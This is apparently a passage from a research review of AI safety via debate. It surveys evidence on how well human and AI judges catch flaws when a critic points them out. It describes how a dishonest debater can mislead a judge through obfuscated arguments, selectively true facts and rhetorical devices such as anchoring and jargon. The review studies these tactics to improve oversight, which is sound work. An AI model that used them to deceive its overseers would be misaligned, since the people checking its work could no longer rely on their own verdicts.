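Most of the detection rates so far come from people who were given a program or a mammogram and had to work out whether anything was wrong, and where. A debate judge instead decides whether an alleged flaw is real. For example, Bob says that line 6 fails on a list of two billion entries, Alice denies it, and the judge decides who is right. Premise 3, that debate gives the judge a small piece to check, holds only if Bob finds the flaw, and it helps only if people are better at judging an alleged flaw than at finding one.

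### Two ways to miss a bug

A reviewer can miss a bug by never looking closely at the faulty line, or by looking closely and approving it anyway. If *a* is the chance of looking closely and *b* is the chance of then recognising the bug, the detection rate is *a* × *b*. A detection rate of 60% could mean that reviewers look closely at 60% of the bugs and recognise all of those, or that they look closely at every bug and recognise 60%. A judge who is shown the faulty line would miss no bugs in the first case and 40% of them in the second. Studies of code review usually report only the detection rate, so we can't work out the judge's error rate from them.

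In a debate, Bob searches for flaws and the judge evaluates the ones he points out. If Bob finds a flaw with probability *f* and the judge recognizes it with probability *b*, the debate catches a share *f* × *b* of the flaws, unless the judge searches too. If both probabilities are 90%, the debate catches 81% of the flaws. If Bob finds only half of the flaws, the debate catches at most half, even with a perfect judge.

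The value of *b* may also change. Bob can give a specific case in which the program fails, which should help the judge recognise the bug. But Alice will argue that it isn't a bug, and she has trained to win such arguments.

Bob has to say where the problem is, because a general warning often isn't enough, as the experiment by Braz and colleagues showed.

Debate also adds the risk that the judge will reject a sound program because of a false objection, since Bob can nearly always think of something to say against it. A reviewer working alone hardly faces this risk, because they pass a sound program if they see nothing wrong with it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are sound and the judge believes one false objection in ten. The judge wrongly rejects four or five sound programs if Bob objects to 5% of them, and 90 if he objects to all of them. The false alarm rate therefore depends on Bob's incentives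 as well as on the judge's skill.

### Critiques written by AI

The first evidence that pointing out flaws helps came from AI-written critiques. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Saunders and colleagues showed in 2022 that such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. They also found that larger models wrote better critiques but gave answers that were harder to criticise.

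McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for code at OpenAI. They trained a model called CriticGPT to comment on programs that ChatGPT wrote. One program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. It checked whether the file's full path started with `/safedir`, which looks reasonable. CriticGPT objected that someone could give another folder a similar name. Anyone who reads the objection can see in a few seconds that a file in `/safedir2` would pass the check.

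In a test of bug detection, contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and even ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did.

That result is about searching for flaws. To study how people judge flaws someone else points out, McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT claimed an answer had a problem, they asked people to re-examine it with the critique. In 24% of these cases, people decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique,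 only 6% received a similarly low rating.

The comparison makes the critiques look somewhat better than they are. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, which were presumably worse than average. Also, nobody checked the lower ratings against an independent standard, so some may come from people who believed a false objection.

CriticGPT invented problems much more often than people did. When contractors started from its comments, they often deleted some and seldom added any. The edited critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems, though still more than critiques people wrote unaided. The contractors could therefore reject some false objections but not all. McAleese and colleagues also found that models that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones, so a Bob who never makes a false objection would probably miss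 many real flaws.

### The cost of a false objection

By late 2025, OpenAI was using an AI reviewer on all its own code changes and on more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain why they chose to let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. Developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. If *p* is the chance that a comment is right, they want to maximise

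*p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose a missed bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth making if *p*, the probability that it identifies a real bug, is above about 21%. If the missed bug would take only 10 minutes to deal with, *p* has to be at least 75%.

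In training, OpenAI instead uses automated checks meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider it acceptable for these checks to be over-sensitive. A debate judge must be more careful to avoid false alarms, because each one rewards Bob for inventing a fault.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote by itself. Developers changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written changes. How often developers changed the code is only a rough measure of how often the comments were right, because a developer may change the code just to satisfy the reviewer, or may ignore a correct comment about something unimportant.

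The reviewer could find many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. This is encouraging for debate, since it suggests that Bob's search may take less computation than Alice's work. But the test included only bugs that people had already confirmed. When the reviewer had less computation, its performance also fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

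### Programmers judging arguments about code

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the judge's task by having programmers assess arguments about code. The researchers collected 648 short programs, about half of them with a subtle bug, and used GPT-4 to write arguments for and against each one (procedure described in the extended version, *FindTheFlaws*, 2025). Programmers rejected 92% of the arguments that reached the wrong verdict and accepted 93% of those that reached the right one.

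These rates would be very good for a debate judge, but they are probably too optimistic, because the programmers didn't depend on the arguments. They had first judged each program themselves and backed up their answer with test cases, and 98% of these first judgements were right. The researchers also excluded half of the arguments for the right verdict, because programmers had found something wrong with them. The 93% therefore covers only the better arguments, whereas the honest side in a real debate may sometimes argue badly.

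The programmers were much worse at naming what was wrong with an argument. Their explanation matched the reference explanation for 60% of the arguments that reached the wrong verdict, but for only 26% of those that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. These figures may understate the programmers' ability, because an AI model did the matching and an argument can have several flaws. Even so, it seems that a judge can often pick the right winner without understanding the mistake. Such a judge may do worse when Alice has learned to sound more convincing.

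In another part of the dataset, a clinician read long AI answers to hard medical questions with nobody pointing out flaws, and caught only 44% of the flawed answers. We can't tell how much of the gap between this and the programmers' 92% is due to having a flaw pointed out, because the researchers had picked mostly questions that the AI got wrong, and the clinician couldn't run a test to settle whether an answer was right.

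### Five pairs of models

The most detailed test of pointing out flaws is in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where all the judges were AI models. One copy of a strong model, in Alice's role, answered a question. A second copy, the critic, took Bob's role and said whether it agreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the weaker model also judged the same kind of answer in "open consultancy", where Alice defends her own answer and there is no critic. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because Alice never has to defend an answer she would not have given.

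The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. The judge could see the whole question and answer, so the critic's advantage didn't come from evidence hidden from the judge.

The experiment's main measure is macro-F1, which is harder to score well on by always giving the same verdict. If a judge gives *c* right verdicts of one kind and makes *e* mistakes in total, the F1 score for that kind of verdict is

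2*c* / (2*c* + *e*).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts, here multiplied by 100. In the first invented example, both checkers were 90% accurate, but the one who caught 60 of the 100 errors scores 74 and the one who passed everything scores 47.

Debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The miss rates in the table are the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted or that the critic did not object to. They are approximate conversions of the paper's error counts.

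| Debater / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge's misses, consultancy | Judge's misses, debate | Critic's own misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 70% | 47% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 42% | 42% | 53% |
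| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 38% | 43% | 37% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic cut the number of wrong answers the judge missed by a third to a half, and the judge rejected no more sound answers than before. The judge then missed about as many wrong answers as the critic did. This suggests that most of the remaining misses happened because the critic failed to find the flaw and endorsed the wrong answer, so the judge had no objection to consider.

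False objections were fairly rare, at about 1% to 3% of sound answers on the logic puzzles and 4% to 16% on code. But the critics were free to agree with Alice and succeeded by being right. A Bob rewarded purely for winning would object far more often, so we can learn little from the experiment about how judges would handle his objections.

Rebuttals rarely changed the judge's verdict. In the successful pairings, the verdict was the same in 94% to 99% of cases whether the judge read the full debate or only Alice's answer and the critic's opening statement. If the critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can try it, and Alice's reply doesn't change the result. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't reliably help, so the critic's benefit didn't come from giving the judge more to read. These verdicts came from models that had not trained on debate. *When does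 debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) leaves open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

Debate's gain over consultancy depended heavily on the judge. For the Qwen3.5-122B debaters, giving the judge simpler instructions cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. Using a judge as strong as the debaters cut it to 3.3, and doing both cut it to 1.9, which was not significant. The gain shrank because scores with consultancy rose from 69 to 82, while scores with debate stayed between 83 and 85. The critic made up for what the judge couldn't find alone, so it helped a better judge less.

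### A tree that can't exist

One of the programming problems that Elasky and colleagues describe shows how a critic can help. The program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and has to build a tree of *n* points. One point is the root, and every other point is attached to a point above it. The size of a point's subtree is the number of points below it, plus one for the point itself. The sizes of all the subtrees must add up to *s*. If no such tree exists, the program must report that.

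Alice's program reported that a tree was impossible if *s* was less than *n*. This test is too weak. The root's subtree always contains all *n* points, and each of the other *n* − 1 points has a subtree of at least 1, so the total is at least

*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1.

With three points, the smallest possible total is 5. If *n* and *s* are both 3, Alice's program still tries to build a tree that can't exist.

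Without a critic, the judge traced the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case. They all worked, so it accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the true minimum. The judge rederived it, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected the program. It could have done this arithmetic without the critic but hadn't tried that case.

### A judge that didn't check

In a failed pairing, the judge received an equally simple objection and judged it incorrectly. Alice's program started with *m* = 1, doubled *m* until it was at least as large as the input *n*, and printed 4 × *m*. If *n* is 0, *m* is already large enough, so the program prints 4 instead of the right answer, 1. The critic correctly said that the program failed for *n* = 0.

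The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for *n* = 0 and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the objection and reported 99% confidence.

This was typical of the two failed pairings. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports how often judges did their own checking when they reached the right verdict. gpt-oss-20B did so 82% of the time in consultancy, 31% in debate, and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67%, 53% and 25%. The successful judges checked in at least 91% of debates. An AI model classified the transcripts and no person verified its labels, but the differences are large.

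Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. Their data can't show how much each condition matters, because both failed in the same two pairings. A critic no better than the judge would have had little to offer even a judge who checked. It would be useful to test a strong critic with a judge who doesn't check, since a tired or overloaded person could easily stop checking.

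### Checking the wrong claim

Encouraging the judge to check more doesn't fully solve the problem, because checking only a few claims can mislead the judge. A judge with time to test only one or two claims may pick ones that don't bear on the dispute. In the binary search debate, Alice could say that her program works on lists of 1, 10 and 1,000 entries. The judge runs the program on all three, finds that she is right, and trusts her about line 6 as well. But a dishonest debater can choose to state mostly true facts, so a confirmed fact is about as likely to come from either side and should hardly affect the verdict.

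An honest debater can also lose because of a minor mistake. The critic who found the failure at *n* = 0 said the program would print 0, but it prints 4. A judge who tested only that statement would have found it false and might have rejected a correct objection.

AI judges do seem to make the first kind of mistake. In 35% to 70% of the cases where they accepted a wrong program, they had run only test cases that one of the debaters had supplied. Judges can also get their own checks wrong. In one debate, Alice and the critic both correctly said a program worked, but the judge overruled them. It claimed a line would corrupt a list when a certain variable was −1, although the line just above prevented that.

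In that experiment, the judge was instructed to trace an example itself and to treat Alice's defence as biased. Removing these and similar instructions raised the Qwen3.5-35B judge's consultancy score from 69 to 77, but made gpt-oss-20B worse. The right amount of suspicion to ask for may therefore depend on the model. A more promising suggestion in the paper is to have the judge, before giving a verdict, name the check that would best distinguish the two sides' accounts. For the binary search, that means checking the addition on line 6.

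### When nobody can find the flaw

An honest Bob can't always find a flaw by looking harder. Alice may give an argument that both debaters know contains a mistake, but that is so long and intricate that neither can find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). They credit it to Barnes, who reported in 2020 that it had arisen naturally in experiments.

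The example uses the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and says of each one that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without factoring the number. If he picks an interval at random, Alice divides it again, and they continue until the judge checks a single candidate. That candidate almost certainly isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

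In the 2018 proposal's example, where Alice and Bob count primes, Bob could always tell which half contained the error. Here he can't, so the judge ends up answering a small, easy question about a part of the argument that doesn't contain the error, and even a perfect judge, who answers it correctly, would declare the wrong winner.

One solution is to make Alice write out a complete argument that people could check step by step. For a large change to a program, this would mean documenting how every piece works and answering every plausible criticism in advance, so debate would save much less work than it was meant to.

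Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose another solution, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They break that subclaim down in the same way, and continue until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. Alice scores when Bob's later estimates, or the person's final answer, show that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named.

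For example, Alice offers five subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so he gives each subclaim an 80% chance of being true but says the main claim is certainly false. Alice has to find a badly wrong estimate. If she picks a subclaim at random, it is probably true, and Bob is off by only 20 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among five more subclaims in the next round, he is off by about 4 points. Alice earns very little, although Bob never found the mistake.

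Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can hold down a dishonest Alice's expected winnings in this way with limited extra computation. In their proof, that computation grows at least eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so Alice can offer only a few subclaims at a time.

For an honest Alice to win, the proof needs two further assumptions. She must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

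ρ × ε,

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. (In this formula, ε is not the judge's error fraction.) An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision corrects this.

Suppose Alice concludes that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, which gives ρ = 4. If an argument has ten essential steps, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, it could be certain that one of the steps is wrong, so ρ = 10. Bob can cast doubt on such an argument without identifying a bad step, even if every step is sound.

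The protocol can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. For code, this rule would give Alice a reason to supply many overlapping tests, so that her case still holds if any one of them is doubted.

An honest Alice may win by very little. Her guaranteed expected score is 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. The theorem assumes the person's final answer is correct, but margins this small probably leave little room for errors in judging.

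## How often human judges of debates are wrong

The simplest way to measure how often people misjudge debates is to have them judge debates about questions with known answers. Researchers have done this since 2022, and the share of correct verdicts has ranged from a little over 50% to 88%. Much of the variation seems to come from what the judges could see and what they already believed.

In most of these experiments, one debater defends a right answer and the other a wrong one. A judge who picks the wrong answer both accepts an error and rejects correct work, so if 80% of verdicts are right, the miss rate and the false alarm rate are both 20%. We can't tell from these figures whether the same judge, given a single program and an objection to it, would tend to side with Alice or Bob.

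### Questions about stories

The early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, mostly about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested 194 online workers, who saw two possible answers to each question and had 90 seconds with the story. On the largest group of questions, workers were right 68% of the time with the story alone and 73% when they also saw short excerpts supporting each answer. When they saw a written argument for each answer as well as the excerpts, they were right 72% of the time.

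Those arguments didn't respond to each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a round of counter-arguments, kept the 16 best judges from a pilot and allowed five minutes per verdict. The judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time with both rounds of argument and 74.8% of the time without any, which was not a significant difference. (They could also abstain, and did so in 7% to 8% of cases.)

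Debate did better when the judges couldn't see the story. Michael and colleagues used human debaters, most of whom had debated competitively, and the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). A model wrote each argument 16 times, and a second model picked the most persuasive version. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. This rose to 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. People score about as well as the debate judges did on such questions when they can read the whole story.

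Debate can help more easily when the story is hidden, because the judge starts with almost no information and every genuine quotation adds some. Kenton and colleagues found much the same with AI judges, which gained from debate when they couldn't see the text and showed mixed results on other tasks. But this can't be the whole explanation, since judges who never saw the story were also more accurate than judges who had five minutes with it. That may be because the later debates were longer and the debaters could answer each other several times.

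Michael and colleagues also examined why judges made mistakes in the human debates. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate too early, for example just after changing sides, so nobody could challenge the judge's final reasoning. In 46%, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. Since judges were wrong in 16% of debates overall, mistakes of this second kind occurred in about 7% of all debates. Those debates resemble ones in which Bob fails to find the flaw, and a more careful judge might still have decided them wrongly.

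### Unfamiliar technology

People usually have some beliefs about a real question already, whereas they can't know the plot of an obscure story without reading it. Carro and colleagues chose ten technologies that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and 3D-printed organs, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people each made one decision. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds of up to 100 words each.

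One pair of statements was about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers. The other debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembered Concorde could dismiss this immediately, but any other judge had only one debater's word against the other's, and the instructions forbade looking anything up.

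People who know the answer before a debate usually get it right afterwards too, which makes the debate look better than it is. Carro and colleagues therefore kept roughly equal numbers of people with a true general belief about the technology and people with a false one, sometimes by randomly discarding responses from the larger group. They could then count how often a debate corrected people and how often it misled them.

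The study's design also explains why judges began near 50%. About two-thirds of the time, people's answers about the specific statements matched their general belief. Those with the true belief therefore mostly started right, those with the false belief mostly started wrong, and the two groups roughly cancelled out. This means the starting point doesn't measure what the public knows.

In the main debate condition, 92 judges went from 41.3% right before the debate to 57.6% after it. The 80 judges in consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The 16-point gain probably overstates how much debate helped, because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower and so had more wrong answers to correct. The share of judges who switched answers is a fairer comparison.

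| | Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer | Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Debate** | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| **Consultancy** | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate changed fewer minds, but mostly in the right direction, while consultancy moved people about equally in both. If a group started at exactly 50% and switched at the debate rates, its accuracy afterwards would be

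0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.62.

This is close to the 59% accuracy mentioned earlier, which also covers the two groups who read a debate before discussing it. Judges across all three groups were therefore wrong about 41% of the time. One of the two groups who read a debate first gained only 4 points.

Most of the gain in the main condition came from people who started with the false general belief. They went from 20% right to 44%, which is still worse than guessing. After the debate, Carro and colleagues also tested 89 other people on a different statement about the same technology. This group was right 58.4% of the time, not significantly more than half, so it is unclear whether people learned anything more general from the debate.

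These judges did badly, given that they had just heard a strong AI model defend the truth. However, the debates were short, and the judges couldn't verify anything. No expert checked the statements, so a few of the apparent mistakes may be due to errors in the statements themselves.

### Strong opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people have firm views. 34 judges with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, and the judges could ask it questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

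Sceptics and mainstream judges both gained about 7 points from debate. This is limited evidence that debate can overcome a false belief, because the sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before it, at 62% compared with 64%. Their general attitude to COVID-19 evidently had little bearing on whether they would be right about a specific claim, such as how well homemade masks work. The experiment by Carro and colleagues is a harder test, because its false belief directly implied the wrong answer.

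People's confidence in a particular answer mattered more. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. This trend is worrying, though the differences between the groups could partly be due to chance.

The consultancy results show how easily a single adviser can mislead people. In the combined subgroups that Rahman and colleagues report, judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth, but in only 37% when it defended a falsehood. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it.

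### An AI that is usually right

Real AI systems aren't wrong half the time, as the consultants in these experiments were by design. If a consultant defends the truth in a share *p* of cases, and judges respond as they did to the COVID-19 claims, their accuracy is

0.84 × *p* + 0.37 × (1 − *p*).

This exceeds the 70% accuracy that judges reached with debate once *p* is above about 0.7. So if an AI is right 90% of the time, people may well score higher by listening to it alone than by judging a debate. But the purpose of oversight is to catch false claims, and they would still accept 63% of the AI's false claims, compared with roughly 30% in a debate.

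Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people working with an AI that is right most of the time. They began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either could alone. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, which would be a simpler explanation than successful oversight.

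Suppose there are 100 questions with two options each. A person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, which gives a score of about 70. A model gets 75% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, they score 40 + 45 = 85. This is higher than either score alone, although nobody has checked any answers. The 15 remaining mistakes are all model errors that the person accepted.

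The transcripts for the factual questions fit this explanation. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer, compared with 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they asked the model nothing. This could also be because people ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern did not appear for questions about long stories, where people rarely knew the answer themselves.

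Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who chatted with it were right only 69% of the time. Others also read an AI-written argument for each answer, a sort of one-round debate, and were right 73% of the time. At best, the arguments seem to have made people about as accurate as the model they were supposed to be checking.

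In the main experiment, 106 people worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 also gave half of them research suggestions. The people with suggestions were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so people were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

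Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants treated the lack of a clear contradiction as support for the answer. One, unable to settle a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

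The second experiment had suggested questions but no opposing side, so its result doesn't show that debate fails. Experts thought that just 39% of the questions would help a non-expert discover GPT-4's mistakes, whereas Bob would have told people that the answer was wrong, and why. But the experiment does suggest that a judge who knows which answer the AI originally gave may start out favoring it, so where possible it would be better not to tell the judge.

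There is also no direct evidence that debate beats an ordinary, mostly truthful adviser when people are the judges. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports that its authors knew of no oversight method that had done so with a modern frontier model as the adviser. The experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't provide that evidence, because its consultants also defended assigned answers.

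### Rhetorical tricks

Debaters can influence a judge by how they present an argument as well as by what is in it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The 68 debates comprised a plain version for each of four stories and 64 versions in which one side, honest or dishonest, used one of four devices:

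- **Anchoring** keeps bringing the argument back to the facts that the side presented first.
- **Verbosity** spends more words and detail on the same overall argument.
- **Fallacies** rely on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon** adds legal or forensic terms that contribute nothing.

Judges chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when it used a device and 49.7% of the time when its opponent did. Half the difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the side that used the device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant alone, which isn't surprising with about 75 judges for each.

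Oddly, nearly all of the shift came from devices used by the second side. In the plain debates, judges chose the first side 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than when that side used a device. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this imbalance may be due to chance, but it makes the 8.6 points less certain than the confidence interval suggests.

The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate of the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on AI judges, and typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect. Training a debater would select for persuasive rhetoric in a similar way, but on a far larger scale and with the judge the debater actually faces.

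A more basic problem is that these judges rarely did better than chance. When the results that Liu and colleagues report are pooled, about 52% of verdicts are correct overall and 51% in the plain debates. The stories were hard, partly because the researchers had picked the innocent suspect whom earlier readers most often blamed. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% for the easiest story to 29% for the hardest.

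Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This difference may come entirely from the stories rather than from speaking order, because each story had a fixed order and the honest side went first in the two stories that judges found easiest.

Recognising a trick seems to help judges a little. Afterwards, 30% of judges could say which side had used a trick. Of these, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the rest. But judges weren't good at noticing tricks. About 55% reported bias in the manipulated debates, and 49% in the plain ones.

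Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. In one story, the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel had suspiciously large pockets. Judges who cited physical evidence solved this case 85% of the time, and the others 25%. But judges gave their reasons after the verdict, and someone who had already picked the thief would naturally mention the heel marks. The higher accuracy therefore may not mean that people judge debates better when they come down to a concrete fact.

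### Whether confidence is a useful warning

If judges knew when they were likely to be wrong, debate organisers could pass those cases to a second judge or an expert. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 61% of verdicts were right in the groups they used for this analysis. Of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, but these judges made up only 28% of the sample.

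In the detective experiment, judges' confidence didn't indicate whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale were right less than half the time. Judges who said they were very familiar with detective stories did somewhat worse than those who said they had little familiarity.

Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 with debate, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50%, and 0.335 with consultancy. Debate made them much less overconfident than consultancy did.

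### What the experiments leave out

The table gives accuracy before or without debate, after consultancy with an assigned answer, and after debate.

| Study | Task | What the judge could see | Without debate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Questions about stories | The story for 90 seconds, with excerpts | 73% | Not tested | 72% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Questions about stories | The story for 5 minutes, with excerpts | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
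| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Questions about stories | Arguments and genuine quotations | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about stories | Arguments and genuine quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | Arguments citing sources | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, main condition | Statements about technology | Arguments only | 41% | 49% | 58% |
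| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Law, surgery and Lojban | A chat with the AI, plus one argument per side | 69% (chat only) | Not tested | 73% |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | Arguments using facts from the story | Not measured | Not tested | About 52% |

The two highest accuracy figures come from experiments in which judges could rely on genuine quotations from a text that settled the question. Judges were wrong in roughly 30% to 50% of debates when they had to decide between competing assertions or interpretations.

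Studies of code review suggest that judging would work best if a trained reviewer made a small local check at a controlled pace, but none of these experiments tests that kind of judging. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept 21 of 30, but they trained them to judge debates, not to find errors in a particular kind of material. Every judge in these experiments had to decide which side was right overall, and none could settle the dispute by checking one addition, as the judge can in the binary search debate.

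There is also little evidence on pace. Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot and found little difference, but people spent that time searching a whole story. Liu and colleagues set a minimum time for judges to spend on each speech but didn't vary it.

A suitable experiment would show programmers a single line of code and an objection to it, true in some cases and false in others, and vary how much time they had to judge the objection. It would need to be larger than most of the experiments above. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one, researchers would need about 430 independent judgements in each condition, more than four times as many as Carro and colleagues had in their main condition.

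## Estimating a realistic error rate for a debate judge

Most of the detection rates so far come from code, but a debate might be about a clinical trial, a budget or a proof. If people catch errors in those materials about as often as in code, the figures from code review are a reasonable starting point for estimating a judge's error rate.

### Research papers

Medical journals have tested their reviewers by sending them papers with deliberate errors. Godlee and colleagues planted eight weaknesses in a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. Some reviewers didn't know they were in an experiment, and their results were similar.

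Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, reported that reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, or 29% to 33%. This is about half the usual detection rate for code. Reviewers who took a short training course found about three major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.1 for those who didn't, but the training showed no clear benefit six months later.

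The reviewers' verdicts were much better than their detection rates. Even without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, which was the right decision. This is possible because a reviewer can reject a paper with nine major errors after noticing just one. If a reviewer has a 29% chance of noticing each error, independently, the chance of noticing at least one of nine is

1 − 0.71⁹ = 0.95.

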